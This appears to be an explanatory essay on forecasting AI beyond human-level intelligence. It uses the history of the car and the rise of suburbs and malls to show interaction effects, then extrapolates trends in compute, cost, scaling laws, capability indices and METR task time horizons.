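# Forecasting AI Beyond Human-Level Intelligence: Which Effects Can Be Predicted and Which Cannot

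## First-order changes and higher-order interactions

Forecasting AI beyond human-level intelligence means estimating what AI systems will be able to do once they match people at most mental work, and how that will affect research, the economy and politics. Forecasters mostly start with measurable trends, such as the price of computation or the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, and extend them into the coming years. A first-order effect is a change that follows directly from one cause while everything else stays the same. A higher-order interaction is a change that happens only because two or more other changes act on each other, as when better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The history of the motor car, the usual illustration, only partly supports the natural expectation that forecasters can predict first-order effects but will mostly miss interactions.

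### The car, the suburb and the shopping mall

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about cars*, credits the astronomer Carl Sagan with the remark that mass car ownership was easy to predict but Wal-Mart, the chain of giant stores, was hard. Evans gives no reference, so the attribution is second-hand. The claim can still be checked against a surviving forecast from the relevant period.

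In *Anticipations*, the novelist H. G. Wells (1902) predicted motor trucks, motor buses and a private or hired "motor carriage" that could travel three hundred miles a day. Hardly anyone owned a car at the time, but Wells called this "fairly safe prophesying". Wells then predicted the spread of suburbs by assuming that people will travel at most about an hour each way to work. This limits a city to a radius of about four miles if people walk, seven or eight if they use horses, and thirty if they have a cheap service that runs at thirty miles an hour. Wells concluded that by 2000 a Londoner might be able to live almost anywhere in England and Wales south of Nottingham and east of Exeter.

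Wells also thought carefully about shops, but that forecast failed. He expected a cheap parcel post to bring most household goods to the door, and thought the big department stores might give way to specialists. The city centre would survive as "essentially a bazaar", a covered pedestrian quarter with moving platforms. He put provision shops in the new suburbs and repair shops along the new roads, but did not predict the out-of-town shopping centre that draws trade away from the old downtown.

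That outcome depended on several developments coming together. EBSCO's *First Major U.S. Shopping Center Opens* describes how car owners moved out to the suburbs, then clogged the streets where they used to shop when they drove back. In 1954, the US Congress changed the tax treatment of new commercial buildings so that owners could write off the cost faster. The historian Thomas Hanchett argues that this set off the boom in shopping centres. Twenty-five new centres opened in 1956, among them Southdale in Minneapolis, the first enclosed mall. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Why America Got Malled*, the historian Kenneth Jackson thinks Hanchett overstates the point, since investors could have had the same tax break on office buildings or drive-in theatres and still preferred shopping centres. Jackson's reply is a good one, but it concerns whether the shops would have moved. It still leaves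 the tax law a large part in the timing, and nobody in 1902 could have predicted that law from the progress of the car.

Forty years later the same forecast was much easier. An economic history from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond quotes the critic Alexandra Lange on planners and designers who were already advocating shopping centres by the early 1940s. Cars and suburbs already existed by then, so they only had to predict the shopping centres that would follow.

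### Two meanings of "order"

Writers on technology often use "order" to count causal steps. If the car is the cause, suburbs are one step away and malls are two. *Second-order consequences* (Bauer, Rosenbloom and Sharp, 1969), a book on the impact of technology, uses the term this way in its title, and New Scientist (1973) described the young discipline of technology assessment as an attempt to predict "second order effects".

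In mathematics the word has another meaning. Suppose that two changes, x₁ and x₂, affect an outcome y. To a first approximation,

y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

where a₁, a₂ and b₁₂ are constants. The first two terms are first-order: each depends on one change alone, and a forecaster can work them out separately and add them up. The last term is second-order because it multiplies two changes together. It vanishes if either change fails to happen, and no study of x₁ alone or x₂ alone will reveal it.

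The National Academies' *Structuring the Tasks of Assessment and Response*, part of a 1969 American study of how to assess new technology, contains both ideas. It describes "spiraling chains of derivative consequences", where order is the number of steps, and combined effects "in no sense limited to the sum of their individual components", which correspond to the product term. Its example is the move to the suburbs and the decay of the city centre. It warns that assessing technologies one at a time would miss such effects, however well each assessment was done.

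The two meanings need not coincide. Car ownership is a counterexample to the rule that near effects are additive and remote ones are interactions. *A Quantitative Analysis of Suburbanization and the Diffusion of the Automobile* (Kopecky and Suen, 2004) models an American city in which households with different incomes decide where to live and whether to ride the bus or buy a car. It fits the model to US data for 1910 to 1970, when the share of households with a car rose from 2% to 82%, then reruns it with one factor at a time held at its 1910 level.

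| Model run | Households with a car in 1970 |
|---|---|
| All factors change as they did | 86% |
| Car prices stay at 1910 level | 22% |
| Wages stay at 1910 level | 17% |

These three numbers let us calculate a minimum size for the interaction. Let u be the ownership rate with both prices and wages frozen, a case that Kopecky and Suen did not run. Rising wages alone then add 22 − u points, and falling prices alone add 17 − u. Subtracting both gains and the starting level u from 86 leaves 47 + u points. Since u cannot be negative, at least 47 of the 86 points required both cheaper cars and richer households.

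The reason is affordability. In the early 1900s a car cost more than five times what an average household earned in a year. Between 1906 and 1970, the quality-adjusted price of a new car fell by 88%, roughly a factor of eight, while the earnings of urban households rose to about 3.6 times their 1910 level. The two effects multiply, so a car became about thirty times cheaper relative to income. With either change alone, a car would still have been too expensive for most families to buy. The 47 points are only a rough estimate of the effect, because the model is imprecise: it puts ownership in 1920 at 10%, when the true figure was 33%.

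More than half of the outcome in the "fairly safe" prophecy therefore came from an interaction. This matters for AI forecasting because it shows that some interactions can be predicted. Car prices and wages each moved in one direction for most of sixty years, and a simple rule connects them: people buy what they can afford. Forecasters struggle when they do not know which changes will interact or how strongly.

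The frozen-factor runs suggest that Melvin Webber, a planning scholar at Berkeley, was too pessimistic about isolating the effects of technology. He held that cars and telephones had become so entangled with American society that isolating their roles was probably impossible. Technology alters social relations, which alter technology in turn, and Webber compared the result to two facing mirrors, where no one can say which produced the original image. He considered transport and communications necessary for the changes of the century but not sufficient. Kopecky and Suen were able to separate some of the causes, though not all. Their factors explain about 60% of the spread of American cities between 1940 and 1970 when measured from the density pattern observed in 1940, and closer to half when measured from the model's own starting point. Other researchers credit much of the remainder to interstate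 highways and to white households leaving as black migrants arrived.

### How many interactions there are, and how large

Among n changes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. Ten simultaneous changes therefore give 10 direct effects, 45 pairs and 120 triples, or 1,023 terms if combinations of every size are counted. These totals leave out the squares, in which a change acts on itself. Each term has its own coefficient, and a forecaster with thirty annual observations cannot estimate the 175 coefficients for direct effects, pairs and triples from the data alone.

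The count overstates the problem somewhat, because most of those coefficients are probably close to zero. The prices of cars and tea both changed during the twentieth century, but nobody needs a term for the product of the two changes. Judgement about which pairs matter can greatly shorten the list, but that judgement comes from experience, which covers only changes of the size that people have already seen.

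Size turns out to be decisive. Take the simplest possible case, a single change x that also acts on itself a little:

y = x + 0.01x²

| x | First-order term | Second-order term | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000% |

A forecaster who doesn't know about the second term will be wrong by about one per cent at x = 1 and will not notice. At x = 100 the forecast is half the true value, and at x = 1,000 it is one eleventh. The process is the same throughout, and the second term has the same coefficient, but its effect at x = 1 is too small to notice.

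Even accurate early data can leave later values of y very uncertain. If measurements at x = 1 are good to within 5%, the coefficient could be anywhere from roughly −0.05 to +0.05, and y at x = 1,000 could be anywhere from about −49,000 to +51,000. The coefficient's sign matters as much as its size. If it is −0.01 instead of +0.01, y rises to 25 at x = 50 and falls back to zero by x = 100. Forecasters could not distinguish this from the explosive case using early observations.

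Ignoring interactions is therefore safest when changes are small, and growth far beyond human level would be a very large change. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), estimates that effective compute, meaning physical computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that pace would multiply it by ten billion. The report does not claim that the pace will hold, and it warns that under growth of this kind "uncertainty margins rapidly explode".

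Large changes also bring interactions because they rarely speed everything up equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), point out that if every process in history ran ten times faster, the same events would happen sooner. But technology can accelerate while human thought and institutional calendars do not. In their thought experiment, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would probably have been different and much riskier. The outcome depends on both the speed of events and the speed of deliberation, so forecasting only one of them is not enough to predict it.

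### What "human level" means

Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system roughly as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They deliberately set a high threshold for ASI, which should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. Superhuman skill in one field does not qualify, so AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are not ASI.

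The two definitions are far apart. A system that equals human experts in every domain without surpassing them is well past AGI and well short of ASI. Authors also define AGI differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse reserve the term for performance at or above the 90th percentile of *skilled* adults, which is a higher level on the same published scale that the DeepMind definition comes from. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every detail of the next decade and still give different years for AGI.

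Sharper definitions would not remove the difficulty, because AI systems' abilities improve at different rates. Genewein and colleagues list AI achievements that very few people could match, including finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafting repairs for them, and translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet they do not consider current systems general enough to count as AGI. They expect the first system that qualifies to be superhuman at many tasks already, because its strongest abilities will be far above the human median by the time its weakest reach it.

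The human baseline also changes. People can do more with better tools and education, and still more with AI. If the comparison allowed any tool, humans could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. The DeepMind definitions avoid this by comparing AGI with today's individuals and limiting the expert groups to the technology of 2010. "Human level" is thus a range that AI systems enter at different times for different tasks, and a forecast that treats it as a single date omits much of the useful information.

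### Which quantity, how far ahead, how accurately

Whether the future of AI can be forecast is a question that can be answered only for a specific quantity, horizon and required accuracy. For example, Wells could foresee the vehicles a century ahead and the reach of the suburbs in outline, but not the mall, which planners foresaw only about ten or fifteen years before it spread.

Forecasts are most often vague about their accuracy. Suppose the estimate of tenfold annual growth in effective compute could be wrong by up to a factor of two in either direction, so that the true rate is between fivefold and twentyfold. After one year, the forecast could be off by a factor of two. After ten years, it could be off by a factor of about a thousand, with total growth anywhere between ten-million-fold and ten-trillion-fold. The forecast is still good enough to establish that AI developers will have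 vastly more computation to work with, but it is close to useless for deciding how many power stations to build.

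## Extrapolating compute, cost and algorithmic efficiency

Forecasters of AI usually start with its inputs because these have the best records. Data on the price of computation go back six decades, and data on hardware spending and the efficiency of training methods go back about one decade. Forecasters extrapolate all three with the same method, which also gives an estimate of the likely error.

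### From a price series to a forecast

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) works through the procedure for solar panels. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Forecasting the cost in 2030 takes four steps.

1. Take the logarithm of each year's price. A price that falls by a constant percentage every year then lies on a straight line.
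2. Average the yearly changes in the logarithm to get the slope. Over the 33 changes up to 2013 the average was −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year.
3. Extend the line. Seventeen more years change the logarithm by −1.7, which multiplies the price by 0.18 and gives about $0.15.
4. Measure how widely the yearly changes scatter around their average (for solar panels, a standard deviation of 0.15) and calculate how that scatter builds up over the forecast period.

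The fourth step depends on what happens after an unusual year. Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of the price, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the slope and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks in this model are permanent, so if one raises the price this year, next year starts from the higher level. A straight line fitted by regression instead treats each shock as a temporary deviation, and it forecast less accurately on average in their tests.

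Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The future will bring τ new shocks, each with variance K², which together contribute τK². The slope is also uncertain. As an average of m noisy changes it has variance K²/m, and extending it over τ years multiplies that variance by τ². The sum is

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The forecaster must estimate K from the same few years, which adds a factor of (m−1)/(m−3). This factor is the same at every horizon, so it doesn't affect how errors grow with the horizon. With six years of prices, which give five yearly changes, the typical ten-year error is five times the one-year error, and with six yearly changes it is 4.8 times.

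| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past changes (one-year error = 1) | With 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 6.5 |

These errors are in the logarithm, so an error five times as large raises the original factor to the fifth power. A forecast that is typically off by a factor of 1.1 after one year is typically off by a factor of 1.6 after ten.

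Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and beer. For every possible past date, they fitted the slope using only the previous five changes and forecast up to twenty years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of faster or slower improvement tend to cluster. After a correction for this clustering, the formula fit the data. For solar panels in 2030, the corrected formula gives a two-standard-deviation range of about $0.02 to $1.18, and a roughly 5% chance that panels will cost more than they did in 2013.

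The 53 series contain several clear trend breaks, or lasting changes of slope, which the model does not account for. These breaks made the forecasts less accurate but did not make them useless. In forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few of the series are long enough to test this.

The test probably makes trend forecasting look slightly more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that showed no significant improvement over their full history. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Forecasting from cumulative production instead of time, on the theory that manufacturers learn by making things, does not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that they usually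 err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### Effective compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of effective compute by multiplying three growth rates. Computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and investment in computing hardware about 2.5-fold. Algorithmic efficiency, measured by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same score, has improved about threefold a year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. They consider this conservative because most published estimates are higher.

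Errors in the three factors multiply as well. The unrounded rate gives growth of about 10^10.5 over ten years.

| Error in the three yearly factors | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All 20% lower | 5.8 times | 10^7.6 (40 million) |
| None | 11.25 times | 10^10.5 (32 billion) |
| All 20% higher | 19.4 times | 10^12.9 (8 trillion) |

A 20% error is modest for quantities like these, yet the top of the range is almost 200,000 times the bottom. If the three errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the ten-year total would typically be off by a factor of about 24 in either direction instead of about 240 or more.

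There is some reason to expect the errors to move together. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new design saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. If lower spending keeps training runs smaller than expected, the gains from algorithms will also be smaller than expected, and multiplying three separate trends misses this interaction.

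Farmer and Lafond's data allow a rough check on the width of the range. They found that technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily, and fitted two curves to that relationship. Extended to growth of tenfold a year, estimated from ten past changes, the curves imply a typical ten-year error of between 60-fold and 2,700-fold. This goes far beyond their data, in which the fastest-improving technology, DNA sequencing, improved only about 2.3 times a year. Compute has also grown fairly steadily so far. Still, it seems fair to expect an error of two or three orders of magnitude after ten years, even if no trend breaks.

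### Cognitive Industrialization

A forecast of only what existing AI capabilities will cost can leave out the investment factor. Hardware and algorithms together improve by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year, and Genewein and colleagues use a fourfold yearly fall in the cost of running a fixed workload.

| Years from now | Cost of a workload that costs $1 billion today |
|---|---|
| 5 | $980,000 |
| 6 | $244,000 |
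| 8 | $15,000 |
| 10 | $950 |

At that price a small business could afford computing runs that only a few companies can pay for today. Genewein and colleagues give the example of the work behind a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids under an outside force, can become infinite in finite time. They call the result Cognitive Industrialization. Mental work that today's AI can do would become a standard commodity with interchangeable suppliers, much as goods did when their production was mechanised.

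The forecast holds the AI system's capabilities fixed and changes only its cost, which makes it about as close to a first-order forecast as the subject offers. Even large errors in the forecast would leave a large fall in cost. If the cost fell by a factor a hundred times smaller than expected, the billion-dollar workload would still cost only about $95,000 after ten years. If the trend lasted only five years, the cost would level off at about a million dollars.

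The prices customers pay have recently fallen faster. Genewein and colleagues cite estimated declines of five- to tenfold and thirteenfold a year for reaching a fixed benchmark score. At thirteenfold a year, the billion-dollar workload would cost less than one cent after ten years. But these estimates cover only the period since 2023 and include the effects of price competition, so they are a poor guide to a whole decade.

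More advanced systems may need much more computation, and if most useful work requires them, the falling cost of older systems will matter less. This is most likely where people compete. Cheaper AI lets both attackers and defenders of computer networks use more of it, so neither side can keep relying on last year's model, and total spending may rise. Developers may also use much of the new capacity for research or for generating training data. Where some tasks in a job still need a person, those tasks become the bottleneck. The fall in cost is a first-order effect, but how much cheap AI people use, and for what, depends on how they respond to one another.

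### When the curve will bend

Every exponential trend eventually flattens into an S-curve because growth uses up the resources it depends on. This is a common objection to all such forecasts, but it doesn't tell us when the growth will level off.

The logistic, the simplest S-curve, shows why it is hard to predict when growth will slow. Its growth rate is k(1 − y/L), where k is the initial rate, y the current level and L the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only 1%, too little for any realistic measurement of AI inputs to detect. A quantity that initially grows tenfold a year reaches half the ceiling only two years later. Forecasters therefore get very little warning from the data unless they know the ceiling from some other source.

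Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects cases in which forecasters predicted too early that a trend would level off. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. Forecasters predicted in successive energy outlooks that additions of solar power would flatten, but the additions kept growing. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted a flattening curve to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, but the next model released was well above the curve.

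These examples are selected, and the essay also includes a counterexample. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines, each with its own S-curve, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour when nobody found the next generation worth paying for. Farmer and Lafond's sample is better evidence because they did not choose it to support either conclusion. Trends in it mostly continue, with a slight tendency to slow at long horizons.

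The essay recommends using Lindy's Law for a trend whose causes are unknown, which means expecting the trend to last about as long again as it already has. In the simplest version, a trend that has held for T years has a probability of T/(T + s) of holding for another s years. The essay dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the era is seven years old and has a 22% chance of ending within two years. Its chance of lasting another ten years is 41%, or 47% if the count starts in 2017. On this reasoning, the S-curve objection is weak against a two-year forecast, but an unbroken decade of tenfold growth is slightly less likely than not.

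### Money, electricity and chips

Some limits on these inputs are known, and the clearest is money. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, that the AI developer Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Four more years of fourfold annual growth would bring this to about $10 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of the world's economic output. Even at the slower rate of 2.5 times a year, ten years of growth would bring it to about $380 trillion a year, several times world output.

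The investment trend must therefore break within the decade, and lenders may refuse to fund it well before it reaches any physical limit. In the interview *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), the semiconductor analyst expects total capital spending on AI to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade. He and his interviewer discuss whether borrowing on that scale could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt some countries.

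Electricity sets a similar limit. If the energy efficiency of chips improves as fast as their price, about 1.5 times a year, then power use grows as fast as spending. Ten years of growth at the same rate as spending would turn one gigawatt, the scale of a large AI site today, into about 9,500 gigawatts. The world's power stations currently generate roughly 3,500 gigawatts on average.

Chips are already scarce and new factories take years to build, so manufacturers' current plans largely determine the supply for the next two or three years. A developer can still outbid others and increase its compute faster than the total supply grows. Patel's interview describes Anthropic and OpenAI as on track to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years. A company that grows partly by increasing its share cannot sustain that rate once its share is large. Forecasters who extrapolate a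 leading company's growth as though it were the industry's will therefore predict too much compute.

If investment levelled off today while hardware and algorithms kept improving at their usual rates, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year and reach about 3.4 million times its present level after ten years. That is below the bottom of the range produced by 20% errors in all three factors. If investment levelled off after five years instead, the total would be about 10^8.5, a hundred times less than the unbroken trend. Genewein and colleagues' nearer forecast does not require ten years of unbroken growth. They think the recent pace could continue until at least the end of this decade, which would increase effective compute about a thousandfold. Current investment in power and data centres makes that plausible.

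### How much computation the best models use

Compute is the easiest input for outsiders to follow, and many forecasts use the size of the largest training runs as a stand-in for AI progress generally. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave reasons to doubt that practice in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which presents internal measurements of the company's models in reply to similar figures from OpenAI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

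Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. A detailed Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), also reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one run.

Outsiders had guessed higher. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Anthropic's Mythos took about 10^27 operations, roughly what the long-run trend would suggest. Kaplan's statement does not refute that guess, because it covers only most of the year's models. Vladimir Nesov makes this point in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, and thinks the largest models may well have exceeded 10^26. But a forecaster who relied on compute alone would have underestimated the record-setting models below that level.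 The largest training runs grow about fourfold a year, so a model trained on a tenth of the expected computation would look more than a year and a half behind.

Overestimates of compute also distort estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Outsiders can observe what a model does but must guess how much compute went into it, and they credit algorithms with whatever the compute doesn't explain. If their guess is ten times too high, their estimate of algorithmic efficiency will be ten times too low. These errors cancel in an estimate of today's effective compute but not in a forecast, because compute and algorithms face different limits. A lack of money may limit spending on compute within a few years, while nobody has measured a comparable limit on algorithmic progress.

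The algorithmic factor is also the most uncertain. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates between threefold and sixfold a year, a difference that compounds to about a thousandfold over ten years. Hardware improvement contributes only about 58-fold over the same period. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of data and model design by training small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, they come to about 1.9 times a year, well below even the lower estimate. Their runs went up to only 10^19 operations, so they would have missed most of the gains that Davidson expects at larger scale. Their result also shows that much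 of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in collecting and filtering text, which may have its own limits.

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for the later stages of training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this model, the same researchers with a tenth of the compute would make progress at about 35% of the former speed. A limit on total computing capacity would therefore also slow algorithmic progress, but not stop it. This makes a developer's total capacity a better guide for forecasters than the size of its largest training run.

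California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the most advanced models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold in about two years, so the lower threshold would offset roughly two years of progress. At sixfold a year, it would offset about fifteen months.

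## From compute to capability, below and above the human level

Even a perfect forecast of effective compute would give only a number of operations, so forecasters need a second step to predict whether a model will be able to run a laboratory or translate a novel. They use three measures for this step. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, capability indices combine the results of many tests into one score, and time horizons express ability as the time a task takes a human. Loss has the most exact relationship to compute but the loosest to the tasks people want done, and the reverse is true of time horizons.

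### Pretraining loss and scaling laws

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast amount of text. Later, mainly in reinforcement learning, it practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Pretraining loss measures only the results of the first stage.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator shows the model the first three words, looks up the probability p that it gave to the fourth, and takes −ln p. Averaging this over all N tokens of a test text gives the loss, or log-perplexity:

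L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

OpenAI measures its models on a sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss (L) of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. The typical probability of the correct token, e^−L, therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that loss falls with training computation C along a power law. A common form is

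L(C) = E + (C₀/C)^α

where researchers fit C₀ and α to small training runs. E is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself, which no amount of computation removes. Kaplan's team left out the floor and found an α of about 0.05. Ten times the computation then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, a fall of 11%, and halving the loss takes 2^20 times the computation, about a million.

Some trends in that study spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), researchers accurately predicted the model's final loss before its training run had finished, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Genewein and colleagues also consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, though they cite cases in which simple laws break down.

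The constants in a scaling law are specific to one recipe of data, model design and training method. The law can therefore forecast the results of a larger run with the same recipe but not the effect of a better recipe, and recipes change constantly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years.

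Losses are also hard to compare between models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that developers divide text into tokens differently. Longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions, so two equally good models can have different losses. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its published series may not correct for this. Companies also use different test texts, so only the slopes of their curves can be compared.

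### Many tests, one score

Benchmarks test directly whether a model can do something, but each covers a narrow band of difficulty. Models that score 30% and 40% on one test may all score 99% a few years later, and Understanding AI notes that there is no obvious way to compare scores across different benchmarks. Benchmark stitching gets around this by using models that have taken more than one test. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and assume that

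expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Suppose a is 1 and one model scores 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one. Its capability is 2.2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 2.2 below the hard test's, so the tests are 4.4 units apart in difficulty. An old model that scores 50% on the easy test and a new model that scores 50% on the hard one must therefore be 4.4 units apart in capability, even if they never took the same test.

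Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale in this way. It puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162. The error ranges are several points wide (121 to 130 for GPT-4). GPT-4 Turbo came out thirteen months later and scored 1.4 points higher, so the scores don't reliably separate the two. The scale also has no natural zero or unit, so rises from 130 to 140 and from 150 to 160 need not be equally large improvements in practice.

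The index has followed a fairly straight line with one clear break in 2024, when its slope roughly doubled. This was about when developers turned to reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI notes a similar acceleration in time horizons that year. A forecaster who had extended the earlier line would have predicted about half of the gain that followed.

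In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the index by company and found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's slopes had each doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Whichever company was improving faster took over the lead. On this reading, the industry's trend line is made up of segments from different companies' lines, so a forecaster can extend it correctly only by also knowing when a slower company will adopt a faster one's methods.

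### The same loss, different abilities

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. In December 2026, Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores from Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
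| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in ability. For comparison, Epoch AI's index, a separate scale with similar numbers, rose by 36 points in the three years between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

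GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining computation as its predecessors, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Its loss was clearly lower than o3's, but it scored 12 points below o3. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) points out that a rule ranking models by loss would have treated GPT-4.5 as the more advanced of the two.

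For years, loss was a poor predictor of ability. Mowshowitz infers from OpenAI's series of models that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Someone who had known in 2023 exactly how OpenAI's loss would change might have predicted almost no progress until late 2025 and missed the arrival of models that could solve hard mathematical problems and write large programs.

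Developers track loss because it still predicts how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies the knowledge and the later stages give the model access to it. If that is right, the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning partly multiply, because a better base model has more for reinforcement learning to draw out. Forecasting the two separately would then miss this interaction, even before AI had any effect on the outside world.

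### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability in units of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method, which has three steps.

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The typical time of those who succeed is the length of the task. Where nobody has a reliable time, experts estimate one.
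2. An AI system attempts each task several times, and a program scores the results.
3. A fitted curve relates the system's chance of success to task length t:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t = h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

AI systems usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works alone for two hours. It also doesn't mean that someone can safely hand over every two-hour task. In Kwa and colleagues' data, 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. If the same curve held at higher success rates, 98% horizons would be about 90 times shorter than 50% horizons, and a system with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 98% reliable only on tasks of about 26 minutes. Nobody has the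 data to check this. In a note on the method's limits published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks for each band of lengths.

The growth rate has depended on the period and the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and compared the two versions.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
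|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figures match partly because METR reused its original estimates for the oldest models. For the period since 2023, the revised tasks give a doubling time about a fifth shorter for a largely overlapping set of models. In both versions, growth is also faster in more recent periods. In the nine months after the original paper, horizons grew about sixfold, compared with the 2.4-fold growth that a seven-month doubling time would have produced.

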